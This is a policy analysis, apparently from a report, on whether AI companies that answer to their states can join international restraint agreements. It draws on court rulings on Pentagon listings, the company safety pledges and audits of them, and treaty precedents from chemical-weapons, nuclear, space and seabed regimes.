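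The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility apply to particular acts, so a state may be responsible for some of a company's acts and not others. A state is responsible for the acts of its own organs and of companies using governmental powers that the law has given them. It is also responsible for private conduct that it instructs, directs or controls, or later adopts as its own. The International Court of Justice set a demanding standard for control in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and armed rebels in Nicaragua, but the court held that this did not make it responsible for the rebels' abuses, because there was no proof that it had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred.

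Suppose the company in Hangzhou built a model for attacking power grids. China would be responsible under these articles if an official had ordered the work, but probably not if the managers had decided to do it on their own. Even then, China could have broken a separate promise to prevent such projects.

### The Pentagon's lists in court

Some Chinese companies that the Pentagon lists as military companies have challenged their listings in American courts. The Pentagon has to justify a listing, but judges defer heavily to the Pentagon on national security and require only evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate.

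Xiaomi, a Chinese smartphone maker, won an injunction in March 2021 against its placement on a forerunner of the 1260H list. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), the Pentagon had relied on Xiaomi's investment in AI and fast mobile networks and on a state award for entrepreneurs given to its founder. More than 500 people had won the award, including the head of a chili sauce company. The judge read "affiliated" with the Chinese military or a ministry as meaning effectively controlled by it, or under common control with others. Xiaomi did not meet that definition because two founders held three-quarters of its votes. The judge also feared that the Pentagon's reasoning would cover any Chinese company whose technology had military uses.

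Congress has since greatly weakened that defence. The 1260H law added military-civil fusion as a ground for listing, and a 2024 amendment defines "affiliated with" as "in close formal or informal association". A company can now belong on the list even if it shows that no official controls it.

Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, lost its first case against the Pentagon in July 2025. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025), Judge Paul Friedman of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted that Hesai was a "contributor" because it had facilities in two military-civil fusion zones. The Pentagon also had to show that Hesai contributed to China's defence industry. Friedman ruled that a product with "substantial military application" was enough, even if the Chinese military never bought it. One of the Pentagon's three main sources on this point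 did not mention the military and another did not mention Hesai, so its case relied mostly on a single news article. Friedman accepted the article, along with evidence of two government research projects, and stressed how much deference he owed the Pentagon.

Judge Friedman was stricter about ownership when he considered the drone maker DJI in September 2025. The Pentagon knew that a state fund had invested in DJI but not how much. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) held that "owned" requires some control, not just a few shares. The Pentagon had also apparently wrongly located DJI's headquarters in Xi'an, more than 1,000 miles from the actual site in Shenzhen. Friedman still upheld the listing because DJI had received state assistance and its drones had obvious military uses. He considered DJI's ban on military use of its drones irrelevant. The same reasoning could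 apply to makers of capable general AI models, which also have many military uses.

In August 2026 appeals judges reversed the Hesai decision and part of the DJI decision, without settling whether Friedman's test was right. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Bradley Garcia (2026) accepted the finding of state assistance. China's planning agency had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 technology centres, and a news article said that such centres received subsidies and tax breaks, so the Pentagon could reasonably infer that DJI received them too. But the Pentagon had redacted its entire explanation of how DJI contributed to the defence industry. Garcia ruled that Friedman could not supply reasons of his own, and sent the question of DJI's contribution back to him.

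Four days later, Garcia (2026) ruled in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai its unclassified evidence and let it respond before listing it. DJI had lost a similar argument because it claimed that the listing had largely shut it out of its business when it still led the world drone market. Hesai relied instead on its automatic exclusion from government contracts. Todd (2026) reports in *Litigators of the Week* that both companies stayed on the list while their cases continued.

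The case of WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that does research and manufacturing for drug makers, shows the limits of deference most clearly. The Pentagon claimed that a state-owned company held 5.32 per cent of WuXi through an investment fund. That figure was actually the proportion of the fund made up of WuXi shares, and WuXi calculated that the fund had owned about 0.001 per cent of the company. The Pentagon had also described WuXi as a partner in studies with Chinese universities and a military hospital, but its source listed WuXi only as an outside laboratory. In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the listing on 7 August while the case continued.

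WuXi won because the Pentagon had misread its evidence, so the ruling does not establish that WuXi is independent. Boasberg also doubted whether the law allows a listing for "indirect affiliation," though he did not decide the point. His doubt could help Alibaba, which the Pentagon listed partly for an indirect affiliation with a state agency.

### TikTok and the risk of future pressure

In 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok from the United States unless its American business was "severed from Chinese control", as the Supreme Court put it in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). TikTok's parent, ByteDance, is privately held, and foreign investors own much of it. The law still covered both companies because it named them directly. For other companies, the law counts having headquarters in China as foreign control, whoever owns the shares.

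All nine justices upheld the law in January 2025, assuming without deciding that it affected free speech. TikTok pointed out that there was no evidence that China had used ByteDance to obtain Americans' data. The Court answered that the government could act on a reasonable inference about what China might do. It relied on the amount of data TikTok collected from some 170 million American users and on Chinese laws that require ByteDance to help with intelligence work. According to Howe, in *Supreme Court upholds TikTok ban*, the Court gave substantial weight to the judgement of Congress and the president's officials, and called the government's concerns "well-supported".

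It was enough for the justices that China might be able to compel ByteDance's help, and they did not find that China ran the company's daily business. This ruling therefore comes closest to addressing whether a company can refuse its home state. But the Court decided only that Congress could reasonably act on the risk, and left open whether ByteDance would have obeyed.

### Applying the test to DeepSeek and Anthropic

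The separate-rate criteria need a few changes to fit AI. Approval of a model's release can replace approval of export prices, and control of the weights must be added as a criterion, because whoever holds the weights can run the model without the company.

| Question | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Does the state own shares? | Unknown. Its founder's hedge fund financed it, but outside investors are joining. | No known government stake. |
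| Who approves release? | The state has a say. Public chatbots and some transfers abroad need registration. | Mixed. The company decides, but Commerce forced it to withdraw two models in June 2026 and could do so again. |
| Who signs contracts? | Mixed. The company licenses its models, but has had to register licensing abroad. | The company. It refused the Pentagon's terms, at a high cost. |
| Who picks the managers? | Unknown. Its founder runs it, but officials may have informal influence. | The company. Its managers kept their jobs after defying the president. |
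| Who controls the weights? | Anyone can download the published ones. Unknown for unreleased models. | Mostly the company, though a government version runs on systems it cannot access. |
| Who controls the profits? | Unknown. | The company, though it promised some computing power for government research. |

If DeepSeek had to prove its independence, it would fail on this evidence, because every unknown would count against it. It would do much better if a critic had to prove state control, because the critic could show that officials have a say over releases and some contracts, but not that they choose DeepSeek's managers or hold its unreleased weights.

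Anthropic does better under either rule, but it would not pass every part of the test. Commerce counts restrictive conditions on export licences as a sign of state control, and it imposed such a condition on Anthropic in June 2026. Commerce would never apply the separate-rate test to an American company, because it presumes state control only in non-market economies. Anyone using the test to compare the two companies would have to presume state control of both. Otherwise, the result would partly reflect which company was presumed to be state-controlled.

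A good argument for making companies prove their independence is that they know who attends their meetings and outsiders don't. If critics had to prove control, a government could benefit from hiding it. But a Chinese company might be unable to prove its independence even if it had refused every improper request, because the National Intelligence Law could forbid it to reveal the requests.

### One company, several answers

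A company such as ByteDance can be separate from its state for one purpose but not for another. The answers below are estimates from public facts, except the last, which the Supreme Court has settled.

| Question | Who must prove what | Likely answer for ByteDance |
|---|---|---|
| Could its main Chinese subsidiary get a separate duty rate? | The company must prove independence. | Probably not, because a state shareholder chose a director. |
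| Is it a public body under WTO rules? | The government investigating a subsidy must show governmental authority. | Probably not, because it mainly runs commercial apps. |
| Could China's creditors seize its American assets? | The creditor must prove extensive control or injustice. | Almost certainly not. |
| Would the EU count it together with Chinese state companies? | The Commission must assess who has the power to decide. | Probably not, unless it found state influence over major business decisions. |
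| Is China responsible for what it does? | The accusing state must prove a link to the particular act. | Only for acts that China ordered, controlled or adopted, or that used governmental powers. |
| Could Congress make it give up control of TikTok in the United States? | The government needed a reasonable basis for its fears. | Yes. |

These answers are compatible, partly because the consequences of a mistake differ. If a court wrongly treats a private company as part of the state, its shareholders may lose their property to pay a debt they never owed. If Commerce wrongly denies an exporter a separate rate, the exporter mainly faces a higher duty and can apply again in a later review. If a foreign rival wrongly trusts a company's promise not to build a dangerous model, it may learn of the mistake only after someone has used the model. The rival therefore has good reason to ask for more proof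 than a company would need in court against a creditor.

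## Can companies be parties to mutual restraint when one side's companies answer to their state?

Parties to a restraint agreement usually make commitments and have some say in how it works. Whether DeepSeek or Alibaba should be a party depends on whether the company's promise gives the other parties anything that its government's promise would not. The tests used by courts and trade authorities can't settle this question, because those bodies treat the same company as separate from its state for one purpose and not for another.

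### The case against

No single author seems to have published the whole case against separate membership, but its premises are familiar from arguments about Chinese law. If Donald Clarke is right that the Chinese state recognises no limits to its power, a company in Hangzhou could keep a promise not to train a model for attacking power grids only as long as the government allowed it. Foreign companies would then do better to get the promise from the government, and the Hangzhou company's signature would add nothing.

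Giving a separate seat to a company that cannot refuse its government might also do harm, because a government that controls several companies would control several votes. Such a company also lacks one of the main reasons for inviting companies. In republican security theory, order comes from mutual restraint, so a company is useful partly because it can restrain its own government.

Amodei's plan, which reaches Chinese companies only through their government, fits this reasoning, whatever his own reasons were.

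### What a dependent company's promise adds

China's government has not joined any agreement that limits what AI companies may train. Until it does, a promise from DeepSeek may be the only one available from China, so the company's signature could still add something. The promise would not hold if officials ordered DeepSeek to break it, but they might never do so.

Singer (2025) argued in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that, because the American and Chinese governments had agreed on very little about advanced AI, companies on both sides could put up "temporary scaffolding" until the governments built something permanent. He stressed how close the Chinese companies are to their government and did not claim that they were independent.

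The claim also assumes that companies will do what their government has promised, which Chinese companies have not always done. State-owned companies kept buying property after Beijing told them to stop, and DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly sent their users' data to Claude in breach of Chinese rules. A company's own promise covers what its managers do without government orders, which a government's promise does not. If the managers have signed, an inspector can also question them about their own commitment, and they cannot answer that the treaty is the diplomats' responsibility.

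The conditions American companies have set for their own restraint are another reason to want Chinese signatures. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced models. But according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an audit by a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, they would do so only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under identical terms that others could verify. A treaty between the American and Chinese governments might meet that condition. Without one, the American promises have no effect unless Chinese companies make promises too.

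### Extra votes

The objection about votes is correct, but limited. Suppose an agreement gives one vote to each of the eight leading companies and the two governments. If the Chinese government could direct all five Chinese companies, it would control six of the ten votes, enough to stop inspectors from visiting a data centre in Hangzhou and send them to San Francisco instead.

Governments have faced this problem before. In 1945 the Soviet Union obtained separate United Nations seats for Ukraine and Belarus, which were Soviet republics, and both voted with Moscow for decades. The International Labour Organization (ILO) is a closer parallel. Each country sends four delegates, two from the government, one from employers and one from workers, and each delegate votes individually. When the Soviet Union rejoined in 1954, Western employers objected that the manager of a state factory was not an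 independent employer. The ILO commissioned a study of how free employers' and workers' organisations were from government control, but it kept seating the Soviet delegates. The dispute continued for years, and when the United States left the ILO from 1977 to 1980, it cited the loss of genuinely separate representation as one of its reasons.

The ILO survived having members that answered to their states, so such members do not necessarily wreck an organisation, but they can make other members doubt its decisions. This concern is only an argument against giving companies equal votes, since a company can sign commitments and admit inspectors without voting. The extra votes China could gain through its companies would also matter much less if every important decision needed the consent of both governments, because China would already have a veto.

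### Can a dependent company check its government?

On intelligence and military matters, the evidence mostly supports the case against treating Chinese AI companies as parties to mutual restraint. No Chinese AI company is known to have refused an intelligence request and stayed in business. But the companies' independence varies by issue, and some Chinese executives take public positions that their government has not adopted.

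In July 2026, Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, argued publicly that AI security comes from openness, not barriers. Officials were then considering limits on foreign access to China's best models, as *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) notes. The draft export controls that followed in October largely spared open models. Tang may not have influenced them, and he was defending his company's business model, but he did publicly disagree with a policy that officials were still discussing.

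Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. According to the Future of Life Institute, a few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, but none of those companies' leaders did. Signing an open letter is much less risky than refusing a government order, but Zhang's signature shows that a Chinese executive could publicly support stricter limits than either government had accepted.

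A company that cannot refuse a state order may still be able to warn others about it. Some American companies have tried this by publishing a statement that they had never received a particular kind of secret order, planning to delete the statement if one arrived. Apple's transparency report of November 2013 contained such a statement about secret demands for business records. Later reports left it out, and outsiders never learned whether Apple had received an order or its lawyers had changed their approach. The method would be riskier in China, where an official could treat the deletion as leaking a state secret or tell the company to leave the statement in.

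Inspection depends less on managers' courage than refusal does. If foreign inspectors already visit a company's data centres and read its training records, they may notice a forbidden project without being told. The government can end the visits, but then the other parties know that something has changed. Inspection is a weaker check than refusal because the government can still get its model, but even an obedient company can allow inspections if its government agreed to them at the start.

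The same test has to apply to American companies. They can object in public and go to court, but the export order of June 2026 and the D.C. Circuit's ruling show that their government can still overrule or punish them. If a company could count as a party only when its government could not do this, no company on either side would qualify.

### When state control makes a promise more reliable

Some invented numbers show how control by the state can hurt a promise in one situation and help it in another. Let *k* be the chance that a company keeps its promise if its government leaves it alone, *q* the chance that the government orders a breach, and *r* the chance that the company can refuse the order. The chance that the company keeps its promise is then

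*k* × [1 − *q*(1 − *r*)].

Of the two companies in the earlier example, the one in Hangzhou can never refuse a government order, so its *r* is 0, while the one in San Francisco refuses successfully four times in ten. Before either government joins the agreement, each company would keep its promise nine times in ten if left alone, and each government has a 30 per cent chance of ordering a breach. After both governments join, the chance of such an order falls to 5 per cent. The companies also cheat less on their own account, because their governments now want them to comply. This effect is larger in Hangzhou, where officials can question staff at any time.

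| | Company in Hangzhou | Company in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Neither government has joined | 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63 | 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.74 |
| Both governments have joined | 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.92 | 0.93 × 0.97 = 0.90 |

Before the governments join, the freer company is clearly more reliable. Afterwards the controlled company is slightly ahead.

The reversal depends on two assumptions. The first is that governments rarely order a breach once they have joined, so a company's ability to refuse rarely matters. If *q* were above about 10 per cent and everything else stayed the same, the San Francisco company would again be more reliable. The second is that government supervision improves compliance more in Hangzhou. If both companies had a *k* of 0.95, the San Francisco company would be more reliable, at 0.92 compared with 0.90. The Hangzhou company needs a *k* of about 0.95 to match a rival whose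 *k* is 0.93.

The second assumption may not hold. China's internet regulator apparently missed the transfers of user data to Claude until Anthropic reported them. Officials are also likely to look harder for some breaches than for others. They may be good at finding politically sensitive answers but have little interest in a training run that would help China.

The formula also treats each company separately, so it misses an advantage of having several companies that can refuse. Suppose a government ordered all three leading American companies to break their promises, and each had a 40 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others did. The chance that at least one would refuse is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 per cent, and that refusal might alert the other parties. With five companies that always obey, the chance is zero. The 78 per cent figure is too high because companies influence one another.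 OpenAI and Google, for example, accepted the Pentagon's terms after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

### Can an authoritarian government keep its word?

The second half of the example depends on the governments intending to keep the agreements they sign. Political scientists have studied the related question of whether other countries should believe an authoritarian government's threats.

James Fearon argued in 1994 that leaders who make a public threat and then back down suffer politically at home, which he called an audience cost. The risk of this makes the threat more believable. He suggested that democratic leaders would usually face higher audience costs, because voters can remove them. Jessica Weeks disagreed in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008). She argued that most authoritarian leaders also have an audience, made up of the officials, generals and party leaders who keep them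 in power. This audience can make a threat credible if its members can act together against the leader, they dislike seeing him back down, and foreigners can tell that they might punish him.

Weeks tested the idea on military disputes between 1946 and 1999 by checking how often the target of a threat or show of force responded in kind. A lower rate suggested that targets believed the threat. Single-party states, the group that includes China, did about as well as democracies. Personalist regimes, in which one leader controls appointments and the security services, did worse.

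Weeks's critics mostly doubt that audience costs matter much anywhere. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard, in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), found that leaders usually avoid threats that would tie their hands, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it is consistent. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser, in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), pointed out that many of the disputes in the data Weeks and others had used involved no explicit threat. When they looked only at real attempts at coercion, democracies had no advantage. This supports Weeks's conclusion that authoritarian states are not generally less believable, but weakens her explanation.

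Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe (2019) ran survey experiments on Chinese public opinion about territorial disputes. Respondents disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened to use force. They also approved of tough but vague talk that was not backed by action. So a Chinese leader may lose some public approval for breaking a clear commitment, but can avoid this by never making one.

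This research is less reassuring about promises of restraint, though, because breaking one may not be visible in the way that backing down from a public threat is. A government can train a forbidden model in secret, and an audience that never finds out cannot punish it. Party leaders who did find out might approve, if they thought the model made China stronger. China has also become more like the personalist regimes in Weeks's study. Xi Jinping had the limit on presidential terms abolished in 2018 and has since removed many senior generals, so the people who might punish him depend on him more than they used to.

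In September 2015, Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through hacking to help its companies. The security firm FireEye reported the following year that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen sharply, although the decline had begun before the agreement. By late 2018, a senior official at the US National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The United States has also abandoned a commitment. It left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. A 5 per cent chance that a government will break its word looks optimistic for either country, especially over many years.

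### What the companies have promised

AI companies in both countries have already made safety promises, and their behaviour since gives some idea of how well they keep a promise when no government is forcing them to break it.

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and one Chinese company, Zhipu (now Z.ai). Each promised to publish, by the next summit in Paris in February 2025, a safety framework defining when a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised to test models for severe threats and protect unreleased model weights. Most importantly, they promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own limits. The UK government, which organised the commitments with South Korea, highlighted in its announcement that companies "including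 from China and the UAE" had agreed to this.

MLex (2025) reported that two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025 with the American companies Nvidia and Magic. Z.ai is the only one of the five leading Chinese AI companies that has signed. Singer writes that the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, and that those absent were not necessarily uninterested.

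*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, assumes that each company's home government will support safety. It lists home governments among the "trusted actors" who should help set the limits and receive information too sensitive to publish. The limits should also match any international agreements that the home government has joined. The commitments don't cover the case where a company's home government wants the dangerous model. The companies also kept the right to change their approach, as long as they explained the change publicly.

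Seventeen Chinese companies signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. AGORA's translation, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), lists Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu among them. DeepSeek and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, also signed, but Moonshot was not among the first signatories. China Mobile and a subsidiary of China Telecom, both state-owned, signed the same commitments as the private companies.

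The Chinese signatories promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, tell the public about risks, and share their safety research. Much of this resembles the Seoul text, and Singer thinks the drafters probably based theirs on it. But the Chinese companies promised only to define "realistic safety risk baselines", and did not promise to stop if a model went past them. Singer suggests that firm limits may have seemed too restrictive when the government wanted AI to help the economy.

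The Chinese commitments also had more state backing. An industry alliance guided by the industry ministry (MIIT) organised them, and a ministry think tank announced them. An earlier pledge by the same alliance led to binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies therefore have good reason to take the promises seriously. But a foreign rival can learn little from them about what the companies would have promised without the ministry.

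### What the audits found

In February 2025, the Midas Project, an American group that monitors AI companies, checked whether the original sixteen signatories had kept their Seoul promises. Most had not kept them in full, including Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral, according to the press release reproduced in the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

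A panel of outside experts grades the companies' safety practices for the Future of Life Institute, on a scale where the top grade is worth 4.3. The table gives the scores from the institute's July 2026 index and from the previous edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Signed at Seoul | Published a safety framework by June 2026 | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
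| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Google | Yes | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | No | No | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | 1.02 | 0.47 |

Z.ai clearly broke its promise to publish a framework, since the deadline had passed more than a year earlier. Mistral had not published one either. xAI, an American company, scored 0.65 and Mistral scored 0.33, so a company can score badly without being controlled by an authoritarian state.

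The leading American companies published their commitments as promised, but later weakened them. The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped commitments to pause on their own if a model approached their danger limits. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its commitment with recommendations for the whole industry, which it did not promise to follow alone. Some of the companies made their precautions depend on what competitors do. These changes may not violate the wording of the Seoul text, which lets companies revise their approach, but they make the promise to stop much less useful.

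The panel's main complaint about the Chinese companies was that their grades mostly reflected Chinese regulation, not any safety policy of their own, and that leaving everything to the government amounted to "complete passivity" about the most extreme risks. This somewhat supports the case against separate membership, because a company with no policy beyond obeying the law can promise little that its government could not promise for it.

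The grades have weaknesses. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their weights, which would also affect the Chinese companies. The index relies mainly on public documents, so a company that tests carefully but publishes nothing gets a poor grade. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not.

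A larger count by the research firm SemiAnalysis found the same lack of disclosure. Of the 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026, only 31, or 3.6 per cent, had a published safety result, and nine of those had one by the day of release. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report on the count, adds that the companies may have run tests privately. Many of the models date from before the December 2024 commitments, so the figure does not measure how well the companies kept them. It does suggest that foreign rivals know very little about how Chinese models perform in safety tests.

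### The newest promises

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai delayed publishing a model's weights, citing safety. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly done this before, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Officials had discussed limiting foreign access to such models only weeks earlier, so the delay may also have suited them.

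DeepSeek published a risk policy on 3 December, which answers the July audit's complaint that it had none. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* explains how the company will sort its models into three levels in each of these areas:

- A model less capable than the strongest open model can go on general release once it passes the usual safety checks.
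- A model that matches or beats the strongest open model, but not the best closed ones, needs further analysis, safeguards and approval from a new ethics committee before DeepSeek publishes its weights.
- A model that matches or beats the best closed models also needs written evidence of a sufficient safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not release it.

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will test open models without the filters that protect its own website, because people who download the weights will not have those filters. The committee must have at least seven members, mostly from DeepSeek's own teams, and can invite outside experts.

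This looks like a company making its own release decisions, which is one observable sign of independence. But the policy is new, and nobody knows whether the committee could stop a release that managers or officials wanted. The levels also depend on what competitors have published, so if a rival released a more dangerous open model, DeepSeek could publish one nearly as dangerous without asking the committee. The American companies' conditional pledges have the same weakness.

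American companies have recently done more than publish policies. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that OpenAI said in November that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. 刘 doubts that companies will keep their self-imposed promises once safety conflicts with profit, but the pauses are evidence that they sometimes do, at least for a couple of months.

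No home state has yet ordered a company to break one of these promises, so they provide evidence about *k* in the formula but almost none about *r*. DeepSeek's conditions, as Yicai Global and TechNode describe them, also apply only to releasing a model, not to training one. If an official asked the company to build a model for attacking power grids and hand it over privately, the new policy would not clearly forbid it.

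## What agreements could work when companies differ in independence?

The voluntary pledges mostly leave each company to judge whether it has kept them. A restraint agreement would need rules on who signs, whom inspectors may visit and who is responsible for a breach. There are at least four ways to write these rules.

| Design | Who signs | Whom inspectors visit | Who answers for a breach | Nearest precedent |
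|---|---|---|---|---|
| States only | Governments, which pass duties to companies through national law | Companies, under their government's escort | The home state | Space, chemical weapons and nuclear treaties |
| Companies only | Companies | Companies, if their governments let the inspectors in | The company | Screening of DNA orders |
| Countersigned pledges | Companies and their home states | Companies | Both | Deep-sea mining |
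| Unequal membership | Governments, plus companies that pass an independence test | All companies | The home state, and any company that is a member | None close |

Suppose an agreement caps every training run at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and an official in Beijing secretly orders a company in Hangzhou to exceed the cap. The company's managers cannot refuse.

### States only

In the 1960s the Soviet Union wanted only governments to operate in space, while the United States wanted to leave room for companies. Under the compromise in Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, companies may operate in space, but their state bears international responsibility for their activities and must provide "authorization and continuing supervision" of them.

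A rule like Article VI largely removes the need to decide whether a company is independent. China would answer for a forbidden training run even if the Hangzhou managers had started it on their own, so nobody would have to prove who gave the order. In December 2021, China complained to the United Nations that its space station had twice had to dodge satellites belonging to SpaceX, an American company, and cited Article VI to hold the US government responsible. The United States replied that the risk had not reached its threshold for an emergency warning.

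A company can still evade its supervisor. In 2017 the American start-up Swarm asked the FCC for permission to launch four satellites so small that the regulator doubted others could track them. The FCC refused, but Swarm launched them from India in January 2018 anyway and later paid a $900,000 penalty. A forbidden training run would be harder to detect, because outsiders can't find it with a good radar as they can a satellite in orbit.

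The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, adds inspectors. Each member state must make the treaty's bans part of its criminal law and set up a national authority. Chemical companies report to that authority, which passes their figures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW picks plants to visit, and visited about 240 a year before the pandemic. A plant that makes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both ink and mustard gas, gets at least 48 hours' notice, while one that makes phosgene, a First World War poison now common in plastics manufacture, gets at least 120 hours.

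Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The host gets as little as 12 hours' notice before the team lands, although it can then take up to 108 hours to let the inspectors inside. The OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection by a three-quarters vote. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because a failed accusation would embarrass the accuser and invite an accusation in return.

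The companies are not parties to the convention, but national law gives them some protection. If an American plant owner turns the inspectors away, the US government needs a warrant to get them in. National law can also weaken the convention. The American statute that implements it lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis.

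The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does something similar for nuclear material. At Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, which belongs to a company set up by the country's power utilities, the operator measures and records its plutonium. The government keeps a national account and reports it to the IAEA. Inspectors then compare the account with the material, and use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. They check whether 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, could be missing, and they can do this without judging whether the company is able to refuse government orders.

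Under IAEA safeguards, a state is responsible for any failure to report nuclear work, even if it says it knew nothing about the work. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that scientists at a government research institute had enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier. The government said it had not authorised the work. The IAEA's board still held South Korea responsible for failing to report the enrichment, although it did not refer the case to the UN Security Council.

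In the Hangzhou case, the government that should punish the breach has ordered it. The company would send false figures to a national authority that either knew they were false or had good reason not to ask. Other governments would learn of the breach only if inspectors, spies or an insider contradicted the figures. Those governments could then demand an explanation, cut off chip sales or stop observing the cap. The company's lack of independence would do little extra damage, because nobody had relied on its word.

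The existing treaties work less well against a state than against a company. OPCW investigators found that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons in 2017 and 2018, after Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The other members' main response was to suspend Syria's voting rights. The most the IAEA can do is refer a country to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. Neither country has accepted compulsory IAEA safeguards. As recognised nuclear powers, they choose which civilian plants to offer for inspection.

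### Companies only

Companies can move faster than governments if they agree only among themselves. Since 2009 the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of companies that make DNA to order, has had its members screen orders for dangerous sequences and check who the customers are. By its own estimate, its members have about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. They have included American companies and the Chinese group BGI, and the two governments did not have to agree on anything first. But the members mostly take each other's compliance on trust, and a customer they turn down can try a company outside the group.

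AI companies could go further and sign a contract with inspection rights and a large deposit that a company would lose if it cheated. The contract would have to comply with competition law, which often forbids rivals to agree to limit their output. It would also be hard to enforce in the Hangzhou case, because courts commonly excuse a company from a contract when a government order makes it unlawful to perform. The company might even keep its deposit.

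The order would probably stay secret for longer than under a treaty. China's government could deny the foreign companies' inspectors entry without breaking any agreement, and the managers could not safely explain why. If the other companies found out anyway, they could publish the evidence, expel the Hangzhou company and resume their own training, but they could do nothing to the official who gave the order. This design is weakest against a company that cannot refuse its state, although it may be the only one available before governments are ready to sign.

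### Countersigned pledges

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wants to explore the seabed beyond national waters signs a contract with the International Seabed Authority, which lets the authority's inspectors board the company's ships. A member state must also sponsor the company. In 2011 an international tribunal explained that the company is responsible for its own breaches, and that the sponsoring state is responsible if it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them, such as passing and enforcing suitable laws.

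That division would require too little of governments in an AI agreement. A promise of reasonable supervision addresses a company that cheats on its own initiative, but in Hangzhou the greater danger is that the government will be behind the cheating. For its countersignature to be useful, a government would also have to promise not to order or reward a breach, and to release the company from secrecy laws so that managers could report such an order to the inspectors. This would require China to make an exception to Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law and the United States to make one to its rules on classified contracts.

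A government willing to break the agreement in secret would probably ignore these promises too, but they would still help somewhat. An official who wanted the forbidden run would have to ask managers to break an agreement that his own superiors had signed, and a manager who objected could cite it. If the run were discovered, China would have broken its own promise as well as failed to supervise the company, and other governments could act against both, for instance by banning the company's models from their markets. A government that refused to sign the non-interference promise would also have warned the other parties before they relied on its companies.

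A company can try to bypass the seabed system through the United States, which never joined the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under American law, and within a week the American subsidiary of a Canadian company applied for one. Other subsidiaries, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, already held exploration contracts. A company under a countersigned AI pledge could similarly look for a more permissive government, so all countries with large data centres would have to take part.

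### Unequal membership

Governments could instead grant full membership only to companies that pass a test of independence, perhaps adapted from the one the US Commerce Department applies to exporters. Other companies would accept the same inspections but take part through their governments. A full member might have the right to call in inspectors, see their findings and report a government order directly.

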